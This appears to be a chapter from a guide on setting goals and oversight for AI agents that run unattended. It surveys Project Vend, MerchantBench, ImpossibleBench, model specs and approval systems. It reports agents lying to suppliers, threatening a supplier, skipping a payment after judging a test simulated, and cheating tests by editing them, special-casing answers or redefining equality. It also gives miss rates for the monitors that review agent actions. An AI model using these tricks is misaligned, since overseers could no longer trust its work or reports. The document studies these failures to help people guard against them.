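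Most of these mistakes show bad judgement more than a lack of coherence. The discounts are an exception, because Claudius didn't keep to its own decision. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Claudius returned to normal after it noticed that it was April Fool's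 Day and invented a meeting in which the security team had told it that everything was a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a more successful phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic had changed several things besides the model:

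- **Tools.** Claudius got a customer database, a better web browser and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering.
- **Procedures.** Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes.
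- **A specialist.** A second agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom clothing and other merchandise, often at a profit, and left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.
- **A supervising agent.** A "CEO" called Seymour Cash set sales targets and decided on requests for special treatment. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits.

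Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its CEO, an AI agent called Cash. Some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses, a problem much like that of agents judging their own work.

Nobody can tell from the shop's results how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the setup and never ran two versions side by side. Customers' behavior also changed, since employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Claudius remained easy to mislead. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. In another trial, Wall Street Journal journalists talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's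 AI-run Store* (2026).

### MerchantBench and the agents that did less and less

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) ran 48 simulated shops under fixed conditions, unlike Project Vend, which was a single shop whose rules kept changing. Each agent managed an online store for 365 simulated days, with a chance to act every 12 hours. It started with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan. It could offer up to 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843 real ones, and demand was based on a year of actual sales. The store had to pay a supplier as soon as an order came in, while customers' payments, refunds and bad reviews came later.

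The researchers tested eight models, each in two harnesses. ReAct is a minimal loop, and Hermes adds planning, long-term memory and the ability to run code. For comparison, three people with no experience in online selling ran the same store, and so did a simple program that followed fixed rules. The last column shows how often the operator did anything at all when given the chance, in its least active 30 days:

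| Operator | Final net assets, yuan | Orders | Profit margin | Chances used in the least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51% | 99% |
| Fixed rules | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20,660 | 925 | 45% | 11% |

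The best agent ended with 27% of what the people had, and 6 of the 16 combinations of model and harness did worse than the fixed rules. The people won by selling far more, though at a lower profit margin than the agents in the table. As their cash grew, they tried more expensive products and went back to cheap ones when those experiments failed. They also changed their range with the seasons and replaced products that caused many refunds with similar ones, which kept the customers.

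Shi and colleagues divide coherence into two parts. Operational coherence means continuing to run the store and following up on earlier decisions. Strategic coherence means continuing to pursue the final goal and changing the plan when the evidence warrants it. An agent can lose one without losing the other. It may check its orders every day while following a plan that no longer works, or stop carrying out a sensible plan.

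Many agents gradually stopped acting. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max acted at 68% of its opportunities in the first quarter of the year but only 23% in the last. Many of its remaining actions were checks for problems with suppliers, and it rarely looked for new products or changed a price. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its store couldn't recover, and then took no action at 355 of the remaining 523 opportunities.

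Sometimes a false belief in the agent's notes caused the decline. Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, but the simulator doesn't work that way. It went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Unlike the agents in the goal-drift experiments, it had no one pushing it towards a different goal.

This kind of failure is easy to miss. An agent that writes to the FBI attracts attention, but one that does nothing produces no error messages, and its store may stay open and continue to make some money. In the payroll port, an agent that stopped halfway would leave failing tests. A business has no such tests, so to notice the problem, its owner would have to compare the results with what a more active manager might have earned.

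Activity alone isn't enough either. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost always active with ReAct, yet it earned less than the much less active Qwen3.7-Max did with Hermes. Agents that used more tools and tried more products generally earned more, but low earnings may partly explain inactivity, since a failing store gives an agent less to do. The original Vending-Bench provides some evidence that inactivity is itself a problem. Tool use fell over time there too, and when Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

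### Simulated money and real money

An agent may behave differently when it recognises that the business is simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' account of how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the test and recalled the benchmark paper, including the three numbers that determine each product's sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore reflect its suspicions as much as its ability to run a business.

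An agent that recognises it is being tested could also behave worse than it would in a real business. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only simulated. According to TechFeed's summary, Petersson replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can. Awareness of the simulation is a weaker excuse for the inactive agents in MerchantBench, because the human participants also knew that their store was simulated and kept working to the end of the year.

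Trials with real money avoid this problem, but they are few, and bad luck or a poor location can ruin any of them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents in charge of real machines had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. A year later, Slashdot's headline about a San Francisco store run by Andon Labs' AI reported no customers and fast losses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise their own businesses and try to profit from real customers. Eight of these businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Human founders often lose money at first too, so the benchmark would need to run for much longer, ideally with people starting similar businesses on the same budget.

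## Setting a goal for work that nobody is watching

Vending-Bench scores agents only on money, and several of them lied to suppliers and customers to earn more. A real shop owner would also care about honesty, but the score doesn't measure it. Anyone who gives an agent a goal for a long task has the same problem, because the agent will face choices that the goal doesn't cover.

In a conversation, gaps in a request do little harm. Suppose the payroll engineer types "make the test suite faster". After a minute the agent proposes deleting the three slowest tests, the engineer says no, and the agent tries something else. If the engineer types the same request in the evening and goes home, the agent may delete the tests and spend the rest of the night building on that decision.

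Even a sensible agent will sometimes guess wrong. Suppose an instruction leaves nine choices open, and the agent picks what the engineer would have wanted 90% of the time. Its chance of getting all nine right is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If a better instruction settles six of the nine, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%.

### Why no specification covers every case

A specification is a written statement of what a person wants, what they forbid and what counts as finished. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals people give to AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would fix what a worker receives for every possible action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers have known for decades that people can rarely write one.

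The same reasons apply to the overnight run. The engineer can't think of every situation, and writing instructions for the unlikely ones takes more time than it is worth. Some instructions, such as "keep the code easy to understand", are hard to enforce because they are hard to check. People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to settle the details later, when they know more. The engineer can't do that until morning, so a gap that would be reasonable in a conversation causes more problems overnight.

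Contracts that look complete usually leave some terms out. A farmer who promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mean to deliver them if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten ones. Such contracts work because people read the unwritten terms into them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom fill in what her contract leaves out. No fixed rule about vases could do the same, since breaking one may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. They therefore conjecture that any robust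 solution will need AI systems that can consult such outside norms.

They wrote this in 2018 about systems that learned from a numerical reward and little else. Today's language models have learned a great deal from text about what people expect of one another, and an agent would very probably go around the vase without being told to. This is why a few lines of ordinary English work at all as a goal. But a model can't have learned from that text which of the engineer's two databases is live, or that the accountants rely on a report nobody else opens, and it has no wages to lose. The engineer mainly has to write down what a competent stranger wouldn't know, along with anything the agent's training may push it to ignore.

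### The parts of a workable specification

*Autonomous Long-Running Coding Agents* (Saravia, 2026) treats the goal of a long run as a contract that should state the end result, the evidence that will prove success, the limits the agent must respect and, where possible, a budget. If the goal is weak, the agent may stop early, take shortcuts or redefine success in a way that only looks plausible. For work that nobody is watching, it is also worth stating the purpose, the priorities when two aims conflict, and the conditions for giving up.

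Here is "make the test suite faster" rewritten in this way, with invented details. The suite now takes 40 minutes.

| Part | What the engineer writes | A shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Programmers skip the suite because it is slow. They should be able to run it on their laptops before every change and trust the result. | Making the suite fast only on a powerful server |
| Definition of finished | The full suite takes under 10 minutes on a standard laptop, five times in a row, without saved results from earlier runs. | Storing old results and printing them again, or reporting the luckiest of many timings |
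| Evidence | Report the timings from the script in the locked folder, and list the tests that ran before and after. The new suite must catch the same 50 planted faults in the payroll code as the old one. | Deleting tests, weakening them until they always pass, or tampering with the clock |
| Limits on means and side effects | Change only files in the tests folder. Don't change the payroll code, install software or connect to the live salary database. | Removing slow but necessary calculations from the payroll program |
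| Budget | Finish by six in the morning, spend at most $150 and use no extra machines. | Renting forty computers to run the tests side by side |
| Priorities | Catching faults matters more than speed. Below 10 minutes, readable tests matter more than further speed. | Giving up a few faults to reach the target |
| Stopping | Stop when you reach the target. If three different approaches fail, stop and report the best time and the obstacle. If a test looks wrong, leave it alone and list it. | Faking the result when the target is impossible, or rewriting good tests until the money runs out |

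The planted faults are the most important safeguard here, because they measure what the engineer cares about most. If the agent weakens the suite so that it misses 5% of faults, and the planted faults resemble real ones, the chance that the suite misses at least one of 50 planted faults and so reveals the damage is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With only 20, the chance is 64%. The engineer should also hide some of the planted faults from the agent, because an agent that can read the whole list can write tests for exactly those faults.

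This specification still has gaps. To save time, the agent might run several tests at once, and two of them might write to the same temporary file, causing the suite to fail one run in fifty. The suite would still have about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of passing five times in a row and meeting the definition of finished. But it would defeat the purpose, because programmers soon ignore a suite that fails at random. An agent that has been told the purpose has a reason to look for this problem.

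A specification like this may take half an hour to write, which is too long for a five-minute job but reasonable for one that runs all night. Anthropic's tutorial for academic labs recommends spending most of one's time on the brief and refining it with Claude before the run begins. In its example, the agent must continue until its program is accurate to 0.1% "across the entire parameter range", with at most 20 restarts. Without that phrase, a program accurate only for the most common settings would have met the goal.

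Saravia suggests trying a small part of the job first. The engineer could ask the agent at five o'clock to speed up a single test, then look at how it did so. That would reveal some misreadings while somebody is still there to correct them. The specification can also change during the run. The Anthropic tutorial describes a file that the harness checks periodically for new instructions, so a colleague who notices a gap at midnight can fix it without restarting the agent. The specification belongs in the file that the harness puts into every new context.

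### Reward hacking

Many of the shortcuts in the table are examples of reward hacking, which means satisfying the test or score for a task without doing what the task was for. The problem is older than language models. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount, it learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

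Long runs depend on automatic checks, which gives an agent many chances to cheat. An agent that has failed the same test thirty times, in a harness that restarts it until the test passes, can end the loop by fixing the code or by changing the test. If it changes the test partway through an overnight run, everything it builds afterwards will depend on a module that doesn't work.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat to pass tests. It takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a test might require a function to return 5 where the instructions imply 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. Agents are told to follow the written instructions over the tests, so they can pass only by cheating,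 and an honest agent would score 0%.

The tasks came from two benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software with many files. For SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that neither the original correct repair nor an empty one passed the altered tests. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten attempts. After each attempt, they received a report on what had failed.

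GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Claude models mostly cheated crudely, by editing the tests, which their instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They wrote code that recognised the test and gave it a special answer, or that counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly. They also redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. A rule against editing tests doesn't cover any of these methods, so it is another example of an incomplete contract. The clock in the engineer's specification has to stay in its locked folder for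 a similar reason, since METR had already caught o3 altering the function that timed its program.

The researchers then varied the instructions and the harness, and their results bear directly on how to write a specification:

- **Wording.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions only forbade changing the tests. A stricter version told them to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if one was wrong, and not to tailor the code to it. GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On SWE-bench wording mattered much less: GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones.
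- **Access.** Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the normal tasks. Making the tests read-only restored their normal performance and stopped the editing, though not the subtler methods.
- **Repeated attempts.** Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on normal SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.
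- **A way out.** When agents could end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 changed much less.

The last result is the most useful for long runs. The agents already had strict instructions to stop if a test was wrong, but the harness kept returning them to the task after each failure. Cheating became rare in the two OpenAI models only when they could actually stop. A condition such as "stop and report if the target is impossible" therefore works only if the harness accepts the report and doesn't restart the agent.

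Small differences in cheating rates matter over a whole night. Suppose a run has 20 tasks, each with a 5% chance of containing an impossible test. If the agent cheats on 54% of impossible tests, the chance of at least one cheat by morning is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.54)²⁰, or about 42%. If it cheats on only 9% of them, that chance falls to about 9%. Catching cheating afterwards is harder than preventing it. AI monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks.

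All the tasks were impossible by design, so these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave quite differently, though the problem continued into 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests.

Some failures that look like cheating may be misunderstandings of the task. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR gives no rates and calls the evaluation preliminary, but the results suggest that even a very strong model can misinterpret both detailed and loose specifications.

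### What developers tell their models to do with open goals

When a specification doesn't cover a situation, the agent falls back on its developer's training. OpenAI (2025) describes the behaviour it intends in its Model Spec, a public document that it revises several times a year. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added rules for agents in September 2025, modelled on a consultant working under an agreed scope of work.

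In the October 2025 text, an agent may act on its own only within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including time and money spent), and when the agent must pause for approval. A product's design can set the scope in advance, or the agent can propose one. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent suggests a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, then waits for approval before booking anything.

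Much of this would fit into the engineer's table. OpenAI wanted the scope in a partly structured record, with separate fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, and free text for the rest. Software can enforce a limit such as the maximum cost without relying on the model to understand it. Every scope had to include a shutdown timer, and any subagents had to work under the same scope. The agent had to keep to the scope even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest. But a scope could be too narrow, because people who must confirm every trivial action soon approve everything without looking.

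A companion rule was that agents should keep side effects small and reversible. For instance, an agent asked to clean up a mailbox should offer to archive old advertisements instead of deleting them. Before any step it can't undo, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. These defaults give the engineer a second safeguard, because an agent that follows them would save a copy of the old test suite even if the engineer forgot to ask for one in the specification.

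OpenAI published a substantial revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revised spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care.

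Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Some of the changes matter for unattended work, however:

- The rule on side effects moved from the highest level of authority, which nobody can override, to one that users can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little, since users could already authorise side effects by widening the scope. One part of the 2025 rule stayed at the highest level: an agent must still treat its side effects as real even if it suspects that it is in a test, unless somebody has explicitly told it otherwise. That would rule out the excuse that Claude Fable 5 found on Vending-Bench for skipping a payment.
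- An agent must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action or by acting indirectly. If the engineer bans changes to the payroll code, the agent can't have a subagent make them.

The revised text also limits how far an agent may guess. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and tells the model to raise its concerns and leave the decision to the person. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that preferences inferred from earlier conversations may never outweigh an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If the engineer has often praised fast code but now writes that readable tests matter more than further speed, the agent must follow what the engineer wrote.

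Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the revision has, if anything, widened this contrast. Suppose an agent working overnight discovers that the test suite is slow because the payroll program calculates the same tax table 400 times. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, it had to leave the program alone and ask for a broader scope, however obvious the repair. An approach based on character relies more on the agent to see why an engineer might object to changed payroll code. Both approaches could well produce the same action here. The character-based approach is more useful in cases no rule covers, but it is harder to check afterwards than compliance with a rule.

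There is little evidence about which approach works better in long runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated at similar rates on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but this doesn't test the two documents, since GPT-5 came out before OpenAI added its rules for agents. Cornelißen also points out that OpenAI itself says its deployed models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. An engineer can't assume that an agent will observe a limit just because the developer has published it.

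### Measurable targets or a stated purpose?

People who set goals for agents can write tight specifications with measurable targets, or they can explain the purpose and leave the rest to the agent's judgement. Saravia and Anthropic's tutorial both favour measurable targets. Nearly all of the impressive long runs had an automatic check, which supports that approach.

Economists warn that when a job has several parts and only one is easy to measure, rewarding that part draws effort away from the others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of teachers who spend less time on creative problem-solving because their pay depends on test scores. Garages that pay mechanics for each completed repair encourage them to recommend unnecessary ones. The lies agents told on Vending-Bench fit this pattern well. It can be better to reward the measurable part of a job less, or not at all.

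ImpossibleBench suggests that leaving the target out of AI agents' instructions isn't enough to stop them from cheating. One version of the instructions told the agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, and another didn't mention passing tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with both, presumably because they could still see the tests and were told about every failure. Explicit prohibitions and hidden tests worked much better.

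The argument for stating a purpose is that it covers situations nobody foresaw when listing targets, such as the two tests that share a file. Similarly, in economic theory, when the worker's most important decisions are ones the contract doesn't specify, the best contract may be to sell the worker the whole business, so that the worker bears all the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the full set of human values, which nobody knows how to write down. A sentence about the purpose is a rough substitute that is easy to write. It may also survive compaction better than a list of rules about how to work.

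A purpose helps only if the agent can use it to make good decisions, and current evidence is least encouraging on this point. Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success when METR left the choice to it. Explicit wording reduced goal drift in the simulated investment firm, but Mythos 5 also misread some detailed instructions, and each added clause is another that an agent can misread or lose in a summary.

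The engineer should set strict limits on what the agent may do and spend, since these limits are few and software can enforce many of them. The target should also be measurable, provided that the agent can't alter the measurement and is free to report failure. The engineer should explain the purpose of the work and let the agent choose the method. This approach works for a test suite because someone can say in advance what a good one does. If the job is to find out why employees distrust their payslips, the engineer may not know what to measure, and the agent may well choose badly. The engineer should then start with a short assignment in which the agent proposes what would count as an answer, and a person should decide before the long run begins.

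## When the agent should stop and ask

Even the best specification will leave some choices open, and the agent will reach some of them while the engineer is asleep. It can then decide for itself or wait for the engineer. Waiting wastes working time, but a wrong decision can spoil everything the agent builds on it.

### What a question is worth

Let p be the chance that the agent's own choice is wrong, L the cost of undoing that choice, and c the cost of waiting for an answer. Going on without an answer loses p × L on average, so asking is worth it when

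p × L > c

Suppose the probability of a wrong choice, p, is 5% and the cost of asking, c, is $200. If a wrong choice would cost $10,000 to undo, the expected loss is $500, so the agent should ask. If it would cost $1,000, the expected loss is $50, so the agent should go on. The two options break even when a wrong choice would cost $4,000 to undo.

The rule assumes that the person answers correctly. If the person catches only a share d of the agent's wrong choices and never overrules a right one, asking saves d × p × L. In the $10,000 case, asking is then worth the cost only if d is above 40%. If the person approves everything without reading it, d is zero and asking wastes money however much is at stake.

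The other numbers are uncertain too. The agent has to estimate p itself, and an overconfident agent asks too rarely. If it mistakes a 5% risk for a 1% risk, it will go ahead in the $10,000 case because it puts the expected loss at $100. L may depend on something the agent doesn't know, such as which database is live. And c depends on when the agent asks. A question asked at six, while the engineer is still packing up, takes a minute to answer, but one asked at two in the morning may wait five hours. It therefore helps to have the agent read the specification and ask what it can before the engineer leaves.

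L is usually the easiest of the three to change. For example, restoring old salary records might cost $10,000 if the agent deletes the only copy, but only $20 if it moves them to an archive folder. Spending $200 on waiting for an answer isn't worthwhile to avoid a $20 mistake, even if the agent is certain to make it. If the mistake would cost $1 million, the same wait is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.02%. No agent knows its own error rate that precisely, so a sensible policy is to ask before any serious step that it can't undo, almost regardless of how confident it is.

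This policy might require few questions. Anthropic estimated in its study of agent autonomy that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 900-step payroll port would include about seven such actions. The estimate covers many kinds of work and comes from Claude's own reading of the records, so the port could easily have two or thirty, but even thirty questions would be far more manageable than 900 approvals.

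Some choices are easy to reverse at first but hard to reverse later. At ten o'clock, changing how the program rounds half-cents means editing one line, but by morning the tax module, the payslips and dozens of tests may depend on the rounding rule. If an agent goes ahead with such a choice, it should at least record it in the progress file so that the engineer sees it first.

### Four ways to arrange approval

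The simplest arrangement is for the agent to ask before every action. By default, Claude Code asks before running commands or changing files, and users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Nearly all the requests may have been sensible, or users may have stopped reading them.

Permission requests can also be hard to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems caused by agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

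People can instead set rules by category, such as "never delete anything" or "ask before spending money". Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

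The group with rules got fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but it also stopped a smaller share of the unwanted actions. Yan's figures work out to about 40%, compared with roughly 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for automatic review. Only "allow" and "never" rules settle a decision in advance, and participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group.

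The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Eighteen requests are also very few, and although approving each action came out best, the result might be quite different after several hundred.

Automatic review is meant to spare people most of these requests while still catching dangerous actions. A second model checks actions before they run and refers only the doubtful cases to a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, simple reading and ordinary edits to project files skip the review. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets an explanation and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If it is running without an interface for asking, it ends the process, so an overnight run might stop hours before anyone notices.

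Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would be wrongly blocked about four times in 900 steps. It would only have to try again after each block, whereas stopping four times to wait for a sleeping engineer would take the whole night. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

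In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode much better than having no approvals, but not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Careful review is difficult, since Yan's participants let about 40% of the unwanted actions through even when they had to approve each action.

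Cursor has a similar feature, now the default for its new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the feature blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked. The feature rarely interrupts people, but Cursor hasn't published how many dangerous actions it misses. An overnight run contains far more actions than an ordinary chat, so its chance of an interruption is probably well above 7%.

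The agent can also put its questions on a list and continue with other work. The Salesforce agent did something like this in its ten-day run, when it had 25 questions for a person who checked in once a day. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the most advanced setups, where a managing agent delegates work, checks it, and returns only the decisions a human must make.

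Collecting questions while continuing other work makes each one cheaper to ask. If the rounding question delays only the salary module while the agent works on the printed payslips, waiting might cost $20 instead of $200. At p = 5%, the agent should then ask about anything that would cost more than $400 to undo, rather than $4,000. This works less well when each part depends on the one before, as in Anthropic's Big Bang solver, because the agent soon runs out of other things to do.

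One answer can also settle many questions if the software lets people specify how widely it applies. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their permission decisions. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach. If the engineer refuses to let the agent delete one slow test, the agent may propose deleting the next one, whereas an instruction not to delete tests would cover them all.

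### Who interrupts whom

Anthropic's autonomy study shows how supervision changes as people get used to an agent. It combined records of Claude Code sessions with a sample of 998,481 tool calls from other companies' agents that run on Claude. For privacy, Claude classified the material, and the researchers could not inspect it directly. They measured work in turns, the stretches between stops. The longest turns had grown to over 45 minutes, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while the number of users was doubling.

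People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the interruptions came at the right moments or prevented mistakes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow or doing too much. Above all, someone has to be at the screen to interrupt, so an engineer who switches off approvals and goes home can neither approve the agent's actions nor interrupt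 them.

Claude's own questions matter more in that situation. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
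| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An engineer can prevent many of these stops by providing the passwords and choosing an approach before leaving. The rest are harder to assess, because the study can't show whether Claude asks needless questions and misses the important ones. Judging by OpenAI's intervention rates, agents doing long tasks still seem to need a good deal of help.

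In the sample of other companies' agents, people seemed to supervise difficult work less closely than easy work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people give the least attention per step to the tasks where an agent is most likely to go wrong.

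### Why people approve without looking

When people get too many requests, they stop paying attention to what they approve, which engineers call approval fatigue. Users have plenty of opportunity to develop it, since a report by Anthropic puts the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

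In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to supervise the machine and deal with its failures, while depriving them of the practice they need to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. An engineer who hasn't written payroll code for a year will find it harder to notice errors in the agent's code, and engineers will practise less as the agent improves.

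In a 2010 review of research on complacency, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't fix it. An engineer who answers an agent's requests from a phone during dinner has the same divided attention.

Experiments with AI agents have produced similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions.

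The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who found the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

If the engineer catches 39% of the agent's wrong choices, the question about the $10,000 mistake saves $197 on average, slightly less than the $200 it costs. The comparison is only illustrative, because Dissanayake's participants were checking finished code, not answering a specific question. A question such as "should half-cents round up or to the nearest even cent?" probably gets a better answer than a request to approve 300 lines of code.

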